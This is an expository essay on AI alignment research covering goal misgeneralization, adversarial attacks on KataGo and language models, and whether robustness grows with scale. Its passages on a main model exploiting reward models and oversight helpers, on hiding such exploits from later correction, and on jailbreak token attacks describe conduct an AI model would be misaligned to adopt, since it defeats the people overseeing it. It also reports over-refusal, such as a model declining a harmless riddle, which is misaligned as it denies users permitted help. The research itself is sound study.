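The disagreement over the key collector is an example of a general difficulty that the experimenters raised in 2021 when they discussed their choice of terms. Hubinger's definition of capability robustness depends on the behavioural objective, which is the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. If a CoinRun agent walks into a crate and stays there, we can describe what it was trying to do in several ways, and none of them clearly separates capability from objective.

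1. The method may assume that the agent always acts optimally. It then infers that the agent wanted to stand by the crate, and the agent did so perfectly. Every agent performs perfectly on an objective inferred in this way, so no agent can lack capability robustness.
2. The method may allow for mistakes. The agent may then have wanted the coin and blundered. But someone has to decide which behaviour is a blunder and which is a strange preference, and it is very unclear how.
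3. The method may use only a limited set of observations, such as the agent's behaviour in training. Many objectives fit those observations, and they predict different things in new levels.
4. One could measure capability against the base objective instead, which here is reaching the coin. An agent that can't reach the coin then has a capability failure, but its behavioural objective also differs from the base objective, since its behaviour doesn't optimise reaching the coin. Every capability failure is therefore an objective failure too.

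Under the first and fourth options, the whole robustness problem becomes objective robustness. The experimenters added that perfect inference requires knowing what an agent would do in every situation, and that anyone who knew this would already know whether the agent was safe, without needing to infer its objective.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) had reached a related result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat behaviour as the product of a planner, which turns goals into actions, and a reward, which represents the goals. Observers see only the behaviour, which many pairs of planner and reward could produce. The agent that ran past the coin could be a good planner that values the end of the level. It could also be a planner that always does the opposite of what would serve its reward, with a reward for avoiding the end of the level.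 Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest pair does not reliably find the right one, because some absurd pairs are about as simple as any.

In a discussion of the CoinRun results, one commenter thought people were drawing too strong a conclusion from the paper. It shows that, without further assumptions, observers can't separate capabilities from objectives by watching behaviour, but in practice they have further information. The commenter's example was a robot that searches for a path using a reward its designers wrote down. On a hard task, the search may get stuck and the robot may do badly. Since the reward is in the code, it is natural to call this a capability failure, although one could always invent another reward that the robot's path maximises.

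For trained networks, which have no reward written in their code, the commenter suggested experiments with prompting or fine-tuning (a small amount of extra training). If fine-tuning makes the system do the task well, it probably had the ability already. The commenter also argued for keeping the distinction, even if it is rough, because capability failures may go away as systems get larger while failures of objective may get worse. The two therefore need different amounts of attention.

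This reply seems right, and the CoinRun case illustrates it. The behaviour in the original test fits many objectives, but the further evidence from the invisible coin and the network's reaction to the wall makes "wants the coin but is bad at getting it" an implausible description. The collapse argument still counts against Hubinger's definitions as he wrote them, because they rely on an objective inferred from behaviour alone.

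### Two views of what has to go right

The experimenters connected the argument to the disagreement between Hubinger's objective-focused approach and Shah's generalisation-focused one.

On the objective-focused view, the danger is a capable system with the wrong goals. Developers have to solve outer alignment for every situation the system will meet, and then inner alignment. The approach is most useful if advanced systems plan towards goals they represent internally, and if researchers can learn to read those goals inside the network. It helps less if a system is a collection of rules of thumb that happened to work in training.

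The generalisation-focused view has two requirements, which Shah called "strong performance in normal situations" and "acceptable behavior in all situations". The reward has to produce the behaviour people want on the training data. Its scores for behaviour anywhere else don't affect the model, because training never uses them. The rest is a question of how the model generalises, which researchers can ask without deciding what the model's objective is. Shah strongly preferred this framing, but noted that his preference was not independent evidence for it, since the description came partly from his own talks and comments.

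The two views attribute some failures to different causes. Suppose a reward function mistakenly gives 100 points for walking into lava, and the training levels contain no lava. On the objective-focused view, the reward is faulty, since an agent that maximised it everywhere would walk into lava. On the generalisation-focused view, the reward is acceptable because it produced good behaviour in training, and the fault is the agent's unacceptable behaviour in a new level. A participant in a related debate used this example to show the problem with combining half of each view. Someone who judged the reward only on the training levels, and the agent only by the reward, would find no fault with either when the agent walked into lava.

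Koch, Langosco and their coauthors did not fully adopt either view. They placed robustness failures on a spectrum between agents whose abilities fail to generalise and agents whose "objective" fails to generalise. They thought the two ends were different enough to name, even though they could not draw an exact boundary between them.

### The change of name

In 2021, the researchers called their results objective robustness failures. They avoided the term "inner alignment" because many people associated it with mesa-optimizers, and they did not want to imply that they had found one. They were not completely satisfied with their own term either and asked for a wider discussion of terminology. They predicted that a better classification might replace the distinction between objective and capability robustness.

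The final version appeared in 2022 as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and its acknowledgements credit Shah with proposing the new term. The term no longer included the word "robustness", but Shah and colleagues still defined goal misgeneralization as a specific form of robustness failure in their own 2022 paper.

The definition also changed. In 2021, Koch and colleagues left a formal account of an agent's objective outside the scope of their project. David Krueger, who joined after the first version, proposed one based on earlier work by Laurent Orseau and others. In that work, a system is described either as an agent, which acts to reach a goal, or as a device, which has no goal and responds to each input with a fixed action. Under the new definition, a system shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new setting and the agent description fits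 its behaviour there better.

To compare the two descriptions, the test computes how probable an observed path τ is under each:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\frac{1}{N_R}\sum_{R}\int_0^1 p_\varepsilon(\tau\mid R)\,d\varepsilon \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{d}\int_0^1 p_\varepsilon(\tau\mid d)\,d\varepsilon$$

In the first formula, R ranges over N_R possible goals, one for each square of a grid, and an agent with goal R takes a shortest route to its square. In the second, d ranges over all N_d possible devices. A device observes only whether the square in front of it is empty, a wall, the start or the goal, and has one fixed response to each. Agents and devices both make a random move with probability ε, and the integral averages over all values of ε.

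The following calculation uses these settings but is not in the paper. It assumes four possible moves, a 20 by 20 grid and an even choice between equally short routes. A straight walk of ten steps across open floor has a probability of about 0.03 under the device description and at most about 0.003 under the agent description. The device description fits better because one fixed rule, "if the way is clear, go right", accounts for the whole walk. If the path instead goes five steps right and then five steps down, no device can account for the turn, because the square ahead is empty before and after it. The agent description is then more than ten times as probable as the device description.

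Orseau ran the test on artificial paths in a grid world, which imitated four cases:

- an agent that goes to a fixed goal, as in training
- the same agent after the intended goal has moved, still going to the old place, like the cheese agent
- an agent that knows only one route and wanders randomly whenever it starts somewhere else, as an example of lost capability
- an agent that finds the goal wherever it is

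The test avoids the first step of the collapse argument because it can classify a trained agent as a device. Its results depend on people's choices, such as how much a device can observe and which goals are on the list. By the calculation above, an agent that had learned only to run right would probably count as a device, even if it ran past every coin. In 2026, Anthropic studied a version of the same question for language models, asking whether their failures are systematic or incoherent.

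### Shah's definition

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that did not require reinforcement learning or a search inside the model. They start with a test of ability. A model is capable of a task in a given setting if people can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with teaching it from scratch. Tuning may mean a better prompt or a little extra training. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal in a setting if, without any tuning, it does well at that goal there. Goal misgeneralization then occurs when three things hold in the new setting:

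1. The model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires.
2. Its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal.
3. Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

Their non-game example used Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The prompt contained ten worked examples in which a user asked for the value of an expression such as j + o − 6. In each, exactly two of the letters were unknown, and the computer asked for both values before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but it asked needless questions when there were none. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and answered 8 after the user replied "6", although the prompt had told it to give the value once it knew all the variables. Gopher could clearly add, and Shah and colleagues describe its goal as asking the user at least one question before answering.

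Their definition separates cases that look alike from outside. In another experiment, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, which it did not know. In training, it could often follow a bot that knew the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which they count as a capability failure. When they replaced the bot with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully, incurring repeated penalties that it could observe, and scored far worse than it would have by moving randomly.

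Shah's definition differs from the agent-and-device definition mainly in requiring that the model be capable of the intended goal. For example, a CoinRun agent might head competently for the end of the level but be unable to jump high enough to reach coins above the ground. Under the earlier definition, this is goal misgeneralization, because the agent pursues a goal and earns little reward. Under Shah's definition, it is a capability failure for those coins unless a little tuning fixes the agent's jumping.

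Because this test of ability does not refer to the agent's own goal, capability is no longer trivial, and the collapse argument fails. But Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional, and they do not say how quick "quickly" has to be. The upside-down agent's behavior also fits the goal of staying near the top of the map. To exclude such goals, Shah and colleagues require that the model score nearly as well as possible on some "non-trivial task", and people have to judge what is trivial.

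### More than shortcut learning?

Goal misgeneralization may just be shortcut learning in agents. The coin's position was a cue that merely accompanied the reward in training, like the mark on the X-rays from the portable scanner.

Much of the case for saying yes comes from Shah and colleagues, who write that one can view shortcuts in image classification as goal misgeneralization. One classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the pictures. Another was more likely to call a skin growth malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph. On this reading, the classifiers had the goals of detecting snow and rulers. Koch and colleagues also trace shortcuts and goal misgeneralization to the same source, features that predict well in training but stop doing so after a distribution shift, and they suggest that methods from out-of-distribution research might help with both.

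The two papers nevertheless classify such cases differently. Koch and colleagues treat a classifier that recognises cows in Alpine meadows but not on a beach as an example of the familiar kind of out-of-distribution failure, while the other paper treats reliance on the background as a wrong goal. Koch and colleagues also call adversarial examples "a well-known kind of capability robustness failure". The relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues makes this doubtful for at least some adversarial examples.

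The main argument for a separate category is that the consequences can be worse. A classifier that detects snow gives wrong labels, but an agent that competently follows the wrong bot can do worse than one that does nothing, and a stronger agent can do more damage. Koch and colleagues argue that an incapable system can only cause accidents, while a capable one with a wrong objective can end up in arbitrarily bad states. Christiano had earlier thought that incompetence might also be disastrous when the stakes are high.

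*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) draws the distinction differently. It says that goal misgeneralization resembles shortcut learning but emphasises shortcut reward functions rather than shortcut policies. A shortcut policy is a habit, such as moving right. An agent with a shortcut reward function takes whatever actions lead to the wrong target. The two behave differently when the habit and the target require different moves. At a dead end, an agent with the habit of moving right gets stuck, while an agent trying to reach the right-hand side turns back and finds another way.

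By this standard, the first maze is better evidence than CoinRun. Koch and colleagues describe both agents as having learned a simple movement proxy, roughly "move right". That might explain much of what the CoinRun agent does, apart from its jumps and dodges. But the mazes were different in every level, and an agent must often go left or down to reach the top right corner of an unfamiliar maze. The reader who commented on the forum post made a similar point, that finding the corner seems much more complex than always moving right.

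The causes therefore look the same, and the term adds a claim about what the system still does well. That claim is important for an agent that can plan a route around obstacles, but it adds little for the wolf classifier. In their table of four image classifiers, Shah and colleagues list the same capability for each, detecting features in images, and a system that can only do that has no other abilities to put to the wrong use.

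### Training on the worst levels

If goal misgeneralization has the same causes as other failures under shift, methods for those failures might also reduce it. More varied training is the obvious remedy. It worked for the coins, and Shah and colleagues reported a similar success in a grid world where agents collected apples and picked up shields against monsters. An agent trained in games of 25 steps kept collecting shields after it had destroyed all the monsters, while one trained for 100 steps went back to collecting apples. But it is hard to know in advance which variation will be needed. Even in the 25-step games, the agent got points for apples and never for shields, so the information that would have corrected it was present in training, but there was too little pressure to use it.

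Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe this problem mathematically. They call a level distinguishing if an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly there and still fall well short of the best possible return on the true goal. A maze is not distinguishing if the cheese is in the corner, but it usually is if the cheese is elsewhere. They study the case where a small share α of the training levels and a large share β of the deployment levels are distinguishing.

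Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest average return over the training levels. Training never finds the exact optimum, so the paper assumes that it ends with some policy whose average return is within ε of the best, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first theorem shows that if α is at most ε, one of these policies pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best possible return there, where C is the shortfall that defines a distinguishing level.

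For example, suppose that 995 of 1,000 training mazes have the cheese in the corner, and the agent gets 1 point for reaching it. An agent that always goes to the corner averages 0.995. If training accepts any agent that scores within 0.01 of perfect, it can accept this one, which will score 0 in mazes where the cheese is never in the corner. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. Which acceptable policy training finds depends on the tendencies of the network and the algorithm, which the theorem does not cover.

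Their alternative uses regret, the difference between the best return that any policy could get in a level and the return that the agent gets:

$$G(\pi,\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',\theta)-V(\pi,\theta) \qquad\qquad \min_{\pi}\;\max_{\Lambda}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\big[G(\pi,\theta)\big]$$

θ is a level, π a policy and V the return on the true goal. In the second expression, an adversary chooses the distribution Λ of levels that gives the agent the highest average regret, and training searches for the policy that minimizes this regret. In the invented example, the adversary would choose only the five unusual mazes, where the corner-seeking agent has a regret of 1, so that agent would no longer be an acceptable result of training.

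The second theorem states that every policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible also gets within ε of the best possible return in deployment, whatever mixture of levels occurs there. Because the agent can observe which level it is in, some policy plays every level perfectly and so has no regret. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of it has an average regret of at most ε on every distribution of levels. If the agent can't observe the whole level, a weaker version of the bound holds.

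This is the min-max formula of adversarial training, with an adversary that chooses levels instead of pixel changes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure regret because an adversary that minimized the agent's return might choose mazes that nobody can solve, which cause no regret and teach the agent nothing. Other researchers had already used this kind of training to make agents more capable in unfamiliar levels, so the same method can serve both of the properties that Mikulik had separated. The connection is only in the method, since none of these experiments tested whether an agent that resists small attacks on its pixels also keeps the intended goal.

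They tested the theory in three grid worlds. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in a corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the proxy is to go to the dish. The third is a version of keys and chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried having no distinguishing levels and having only distinguishing levels.

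With ordinary training on randomly sampled levels, agents pursued the proxy in the corner and keys worlds until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the dish world, 1% was enough to prevent this. Since 2% had been enough in CoinRun, there is probably no general safe percentage. The regret-based methods kept a store of levels where the agent's regret seemed high and trained on these more often. In the corner world, all of these methods produced agents that went for the cheese when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer.

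The best results came from a method that also makes small random edits to the stored levels, combined with an exact calculation of the highest possible return in each level. It succeeded in all three worlds at every share above zero. But developers can do this calculation only in simple worlds like these. When the same method had to estimate the highest return from the agent's best result so far, it did worse than ordinary training in keys and chests. High returns were hard to reach by chance in the levels with few chests, so the estimate was too low and the adversary failed to select the levels that mattered.

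The guarantee also shares a limit with adversarial training, in that it covers only the levels the adversary can choose. When no training level was distinguishing, the methods failed unless the edits could create distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in the rare levels the adversary finds, but they acknowledge that designers may have made mistakes in exactly these cases.

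## 2021 to 2026: does adversarial robustness matter for alignment?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on levels chosen by an adversary to help them keep the intended goal. Since 2013, adversarial robustness had meant resisting altered inputs, and it is less obvious that alignment researchers need models to do that.

According to a common view, adversarial robustness doesn't matter for alignment. Adversarial examples make a model misjudge its input, and more capable models make fewer misjudgments, so the weakness should fade as models improve. Adam Gleave (2023) wrote in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* that the safety community had often assumed this. Koch and colleagues had also classed adversarial examples as failures of capability rather than of objective.

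Some people defended the assumption in writing. In the thread *Adversarial examples suggest to me that by default ML systems don't necessarily …*, one participant argued that vision models make different mistakes from people, but that the mistakes become more alike as models grow. Another thought this might come too late, because if the first AI systems to transform the world have slightly wrong values, it may not help that the problem would have been solved ten years later. In the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a commenter recalled having been "utterly certain" that strong Go programs had learned the game's few concepts robustly, before the experiments described below changed their mind.

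### Two separate problems, with one exception

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divided ML safety into four problems. Robustness meant withstanding adversaries and rare, extreme events. Alignment meant building models that represent human values and pursue them safely. The other two were monitoring, which meant finding hazards inside models, and external safety, which covered problems such as cyberattacks on the systems around a model.

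"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) includes much the same problem under both robustness and alignment. The robustness section describes "competent errors", such as a digital assistant that knows how to book a flight with a credit card but picks the wrong destination. Researchers soon called this goal misgeneralization. The alignment section covers the risk that a system's written objective may differ from the one it pursues in practice.

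They also made one direct connection between the two problems. If one neural network scores how good outcomes are and another learns to maximise that score, the second is rewarded for finding the first one's errors, much as an attacker looks for adversarial examples. They therefore wanted learned reward functions to be adversarially robust, and wanted developers to test them regularly for loopholes. They gave this only about a paragraph, but Gleave built a research agenda on the same idea.

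### The helper-model argument

Gleave, who works at the research nonprofit FAR.AI, was not mainly worried about attackers fooling a powerful AI system. He thought that an aligned system with this weakness would not necessarily be dangerous. His concern was the weaker models that developers use to align the powerful one, which he called helpers. The argument has four steps:

1. Most plans for aligning a powerful main model rely on helper models to train it or check it.
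2. The helpers are open to adversarial attack, like all current machine-learning systems that do anything non-trivial.
3. Training, or the main model's own aims, pushes the main model towards outputs that exploit the helpers.
4. The main model therefore learns behaviour that the helpers wrongly approve of, and ends up misaligned.

The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the main model then trains to get high scores from the reward model. Gleave rated this and four other kinds of plan, stressing that the ratings were subjective.

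| Plan | Main model's ability to exploit the helper | Main model's incentive to do so | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work they could not judge alone | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating people | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated amplification, in which a model that imitates people consults copies of itself and then learns from the result | High | Low | Medium |
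| Auditing tools, such as tests and methods for looking inside a model | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

In Hubinger's vocabulary, the failure this argument describes is one of outer alignment. The reward model's score is the base objective, and the main model may pursue it in every situation. But because the reward model is not adversarially robust, the score stops matching what people want. A capability failure in one model thus gives another model the wrong objective, so adversarial weakness is not merely a capability problem.

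### How strong is each step?

The first step describes common practice fairly well, but developers may be able to avoid it. A commenter on Gleave's post pointed to direct preference optimization, which trains the main model on people's comparisons of outputs without a separate reward model. Gleave suspected, but was not certain, that this only hides the problem, because the method starts from the same mathematical objective.

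The third step does not require a scheming model. The adversary can be the training algorithm itself. Suppose, to invent an example, that a reward model badly overrates one answer in a thousand, and gives these answers higher scores than any honest answer. If the main model produces N random answers and the developers keep the one with the highest score, the chance that they keep an overrated one is

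$$1-(1-0.001)^N$$

If a reward model is 99.9% accurate on average, the chance that it makes at least one error is 0.1% for one answer, about 10% for 100 answers and about 63% for 1,000. Choosing the answer it scores highest out of many brings its performance close to the worst case, despite the good average. Reinforcement learning selects answers in a similar way.

Real reward models do fail like this. Gleave cites work on summarising text in which the reward model gave high scores to gibberish. Developers usually respond by penalising the main model for moving too far from its original behaviour, which keeps it away from most of the reward model's errors but also limits how much it can improve. He also found an example in adversarial training, where the attack serves as the helper. Some networks trained this way learned to resist the attack used in training but did not become robust, and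 they still failed on adversarial examples made for another network.

The fourth step is the most doubtful. The same commenter argued that ordinary training from human feedback corrects itself. When the main model finds an error in the reward model, people see the resulting answers and mark them down, and the reward model learns from this. The reward model only has to be right about the answers that the current main model tends to give, not about every possible input. On this view, poor robustness just means that developers need more human feedback, and larger models had so far needed less of it.

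Gleave accepted much of this for the simple case but had two concerns. The extra feedback might be enormous if people had to correct most errors one by one, since fixing one adversarial example does not reliably fix the next. People also can only correct answers they can judge. Scalable oversight is meant for tasks whose answers they can't judge, such as writing a proof or program too long to check, so correction may fail on the tasks where developers rely on helpers most.

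Gleave and the commenter also disagreed about what happens if the main model exploits the reward model for a while. The commenter expected harmless failures, mostly a less useful product, which developers would have commercial reasons to fix. Gleave worried that training would by then have rewarded a part of the model that works against people's interests, and that later corrections might teach this part to hide better instead of removing it. Neither offered an experiment that settles this question. How serious the helper argument is depends more on the answer than on whether helpers can be fooled.

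Gleave preferred methods that tolerate fallible helper systems, because a decade of work on robustness had brought only modest progress. For example, developers could keep the main model from querying an auditing tool, or use several unrelated helper systems. They could also return the main model to an earlier version each time they correct the reward model, so that the main model never keeps what it learned from an exploit.

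He also estimated how likely the problem was to solve itself, giving a 20% chance that researchers solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms the world, a 45% chance that they solve it afterwards and a 35% chance that they never do. By "solved" he meant only that nobody could in practice exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. He therefore thought the most likely outcome was a solution that arrives too late for the helpers used to align the first transformative systems.

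### Superhuman Go programs

The second step, that helpers are vulnerable to attack, might fail for sufficiently capable models. The board game Go was a good test because programs had become far stronger than people. These programs also seemed unusually hard to attack. They are trained to beat an opponent, so resisting adversaries is their main purpose, and they check their neural network's judgements by searching through possible moves. With unlimited search, they would play perfectly.

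In 2022, Wang and colleagues, including Gleave, trained an adversary against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The adversary learned by playing against KataGo, which stayed fixed. Its training took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, but it beat a superhuman version of the program in 97% of games. It won by luring KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well.

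Search helped KataGo resist attacks but didn't remove its weakness. The researchers' first adversary won 99% of games against KataGo without search, but lost once KataGo searched even 32 positions per move. A later one, the cyclic adversary, leads KataGo to misjudge a ring-shaped group of stones. It still won 76% of games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, although 2,048 are enough for strongly superhuman play.

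The adversary also won about 3% of games against two other strong programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, without having trained against them, which is more than human professionals win. A Go player on the team learned the strategy and, after a few games of trial and error, frequently beat Leela Zero. Separately, researchers at DeepMind exploited their own copy of AlphaZero, which had learned Go by playing against itself.

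One of the researchers recalled that, before there were results, about half of the people who commented on the plan thought such a weakness extremely unlikely, while the other half thought it too obvious to be worth demonstrating. After the results, one reader called the attack a curiosity. The reader attributed it to a flaw in how a particular type of network handles large rings of stones, and thought new training would almost certainly fix it.

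Tseng and colleagues tested that prediction in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), using three defences that FAR.AI describes in *Beyond the Board*. The first was training KataGo on positions built to teach it about the attack, which its developers had already done. The second was training attackers and defenders in alternating rounds, and the third was replacing KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which has a quite different design. Some of the defences stopped the original attack, but none withstood a newly trained adversary. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring trick, so the defended programs had learned to handle particular positions without learning the general idea.

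KataGo's objective was still to win, but it misjudged the board, so this is a failure of capability robustness and, in Christiano's terms, a benign one. But the helper argument relies on failures of this kind. If a model that judges Go positions can be superhuman on average and still approve a losing position when someone searches for its errors, a model that judges essays or computer programs might do the same.

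The comparison has limits. Wang's adversary played against a frozen target, whereas developers can keep correcting a reward model. One participant in the online discussion also doubted that the Go results reveal much about language models, because KataGo's network is tiny by comparison, and cited a mathematical theory that very large networks could be robust where small ones cannot. The theorem behind that theory proves only that, under certain assumptions about the data, large size is necessary for robustness, not that it is sufficient.

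### Trying to remove one kind of failure

A helper such as a reward model may not need to be right about everything. Gleave imagined a reward model for a self-driving car that gives 1 point for arriving and deducts 10 for a crash, but wrongly gives 3 for circling the block when someone has put certain stickers on the road signs. The stickers could make the car circle the block, which would be annoying but wouldn't kill anyone. Adversarial training might be enough to meet the standard Christiano had proposed in 2018, that a model only has to avoid catastrophic mistakes.

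Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried this in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022). They used injuries in fiction as an artificial stand-in for a catastrophe. One language model wrote continuations of short pieces of fiction, and the system was never to output a continuation in which someone gets injured. A second model, a classifier, blocked any continuation it scored as too likely to contain an injury. They could set a very strict threshold because blocking many harmless continuations barely reduced the quality of those that remained.

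Before any adversarial training, the filter reduced the share of continuations with an injury on ordinary story prompts from about 2.4% to 0.003%, which was close to the lowest rate the researchers could measure. They then paid contractors to look for injuries that the classifier would miss, partly with a software tool that suggested changes to the text, and trained the classifier on the examples the contractors found.

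| Measure | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a contractor to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Time for a contractor to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training did not make the classifier worse on ordinary prompts. On average, it let through 3 injuries in 100,000 continuations, but in the worst case, one person with a good tool could still make it fail within half an hour. Training doubled the time this took, which was progress, but the aim had been to eliminate failures. Gleave cited the experiment as evidence that language models remain exploitable even after extensive adversarial training.

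The experiment also made the defender's task easier in some ways. The classifier had only one kind of failure to catch and could be overcautious. A reward model has to rank good answers as well as block terrible ones, so a developer can't simply make it stricter. On the other hand, the classifier and the story-writing model were small by later standards.

### Does robustness grow with capability?

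In his talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Gleave gave the best reason for optimism. Researchers failed to solve some problems for more than a decade, then solved them mostly by using more computing power and data, and adversarial robustness might be another such problem. The helper argument depends on how fast robustness improves relative to general ability. If robustness improves more slowly, the gap between a model's average and worst-case performance will widen, even though each new model is harder to fool than the last.

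For images, he found support for both sides. Researchers had made networks more robust by making them deeper, with little effect on ordinary accuracy. But by early 2023, the best classifiers labeled 91.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, while the best proven accuracy he cited was 77.8% against attackers limited to small changes, and 54.6% when the limit was three times as large. In the debate over Go, one participant pointed to plots by Miller and colleagues and others comparing accuracy on ordinary and shifted data. Models trained on more data did better than the trend line predicts on natural shifts but mostly worse under attack, where adversarial training helped much more.

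FAR.AI then ran the test on language models. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024) explained that such trends could show which robustness problems would go away with larger models and which would need new methods. *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (2024) tested models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters on simple classification tasks. All of them were accurate on ordinary text. One attack added random tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads, and the other used the model's gradient to search for the most damaging tokens.

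Larger models tended to resist the attacks better, though the effect was weak and noisy without adversarial training and much clearer with it. A larger model needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given level of robustness, but it needed more computing power overall because each example took more to process. For instance, a model ten times as large that needs a third as many examples still needs more than three times as much computing power.

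In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues (2025) extended the work to more kinds of models and attacks, and confirmed that larger models are not consistently more robust without explicit safety training. Attack success rose smoothly with the attacker's computing power, even against adversarially trained models. In every model they studied, attackers gained more from extra computing power than defenders did from more adversarial training. However, Howe and colleagues extrapolated that larger adversarially trained models might give defenders the advantage in the long run.

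The researchers aimed to measure the worst case, but, as with the image defences, the results give only an upper bound on robustness. Because the rise is smooth, there is also no natural budget at which to stop. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, a claim of robustness is incomplete unless its domain includes the attacker's computing power.

A model can also use more computing power while it answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), an OpenAI group led by Wojciech Zaremba, who had co-written the 2013 paper on adversarial examples, varied how long o1-preview and o1-mini worked on a problem before answering. Both are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps. The researchers did no adversarial training for the tasks. Longer reasoning made the models more robust across a range of attacks, and in many cases the attacker's success rate fell towards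 zero.

This is the best evidence for the view that capability brings robustness, since the models became harder to fool just by thinking longer. But the researchers tested known attacks, and success rates near zero against these do not rule out better ones, as the broken image defences had shown. There were also exceptions, notably where the rules left it unclear whether a request was allowed. More reasoning can help a model apply a clear rule, but it can't settle what an ambiguous one means. A reward model for hard-to-specify human preferences would meet many ambiguous cases.

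*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) combined each language model's results on standard ability tests into a single capability score, then measured how closely, across many models, scores on each safety benchmark correlated with capability. Many correlated closely, so developers could present general capability gains as progress on safety. Among the robustness benchmarks, scores on fixed sets of tricky questions rose with capability, but resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what it was trained to refuse, did not rise in the same way.

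The difference makes sense given what the tests measure. A fixed set of tricky questions was adversarial when people wrote it, usually to fool older models. For a new model it is a harder test set, and the score is an average over it. A jailbreak test comes closer to measuring the worst case, because someone is still looking for an input that gets past the current model's safeguards. A rising score on a fixed set is therefore weak evidence that a model would be safe as a helper, where the main model keeps searching for inputs that fool it.

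In June 2026, FAR.AI reported more direct tests of helpers, in which a lie detector helped oversee the training of Llama and Qwen models of different sizes on human preferences. Undetected deception was rarer in larger models, which is encouraging for this plan. But the result held only when the detector's training data covered the kind of data the main model was training on, so it depended on avoiding a distribution shift.

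## 2023 to 2026: language models and two senses of "robustly aligned"

A language model is first trained to predict text, much of it from the internet, and it can reproduce the insults and dangerous instructions in that text. To turn it into a chatbot, developers train it further on examples of instructions being followed and on people's comparisons between answers. They usually want a model that is "helpful and harmless", which answers ordinary questions and declines requests that could do damage. A jailbreak test measures whether the model keeps refusing when someone tries to get around this training. From 2023, many researchers treated the result as a measure of alignment.

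Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, observed that harmlessness is harder to evaluate than helpfulness, and that almost all methods rely on test cases written by people. Refusals are easy to count, and *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) labelled each response to a harmful prompt "Good Bot" for a refusal, "Bad Bot" for a harmful answer on the topic, or "Unclear" for anything else. In *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM* (Cao, Cao and colleagues, 2023), the "alignment check function" only checks whether the model's output starts with a phrase such as "I'm sorry".

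By this measure, a model that refuses everything is perfectly aligned, just as a classifier that labels every X-ray "healthy" is perfectly stable. Wei and colleagues saw something close to this in Claude v1.3, a 2023 Anthropic model, which refused every harmful request framed as role play but also refused a harmless riddle about a unicorn framed the same way. Researchers therefore also test how often a model answers harmless questions. In *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), ordinary training on human preferences cut the harmful outputs of a small open model from 5.88% to 2.12%, but worsened its score on a test of needless refusals from 20.00 to 29.33 (lower is better).

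### Adversarial alignment

Carlini and colleagues asked whether a model stays aligned when a user constructs the worst possible input, and called this property "adversarial alignment". They adapted the idea from research on images, but counted an attack as successful when it produced harmful output rather than a wrong label. To measure harm automatically, they checked the output against a list of toxic words.

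In their first experiment, an attacker could add up to 30 tokens to a user's message, and two existing automatic methods searched for the most damaging ones. With the tokens placed after the question, the stronger method succeeded 84% of the time against GPT-2 and 61% against LLaMA, neither of which had alignment training. It succeeded 8% of the time against Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained to avoid toxic output, so alignment training seemed to be a good defence.

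The researchers then tested how well the attacks worked. By trying very large numbers of short token sequences on GPT-2, they found inputs that made it produce a particular, very unlikely next word. They used the automatic methods to search for any input with the same effect, knowing that at least one existed. The stronger method solved 11.1% of these problems, and 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Its failure against Vicuna was therefore weak evidence that Vicuna was robust.

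Models that accept images were far easier to attack, because pixel values vary almost continuously and the gradient methods from image research work on them. Carlini and colleagues made all four of the image-accepting models they tested produce toxic text every time. They conjectured that a better text attack would also succeed against text-only models. Within months, Cao and colleagues reported that a newer automatic attack got past a version of Vicuna in 98.7% of cases. The two tests differ, because Cao and colleagues counted any meaningful answer to a harmful request, without a refusal, as a success.

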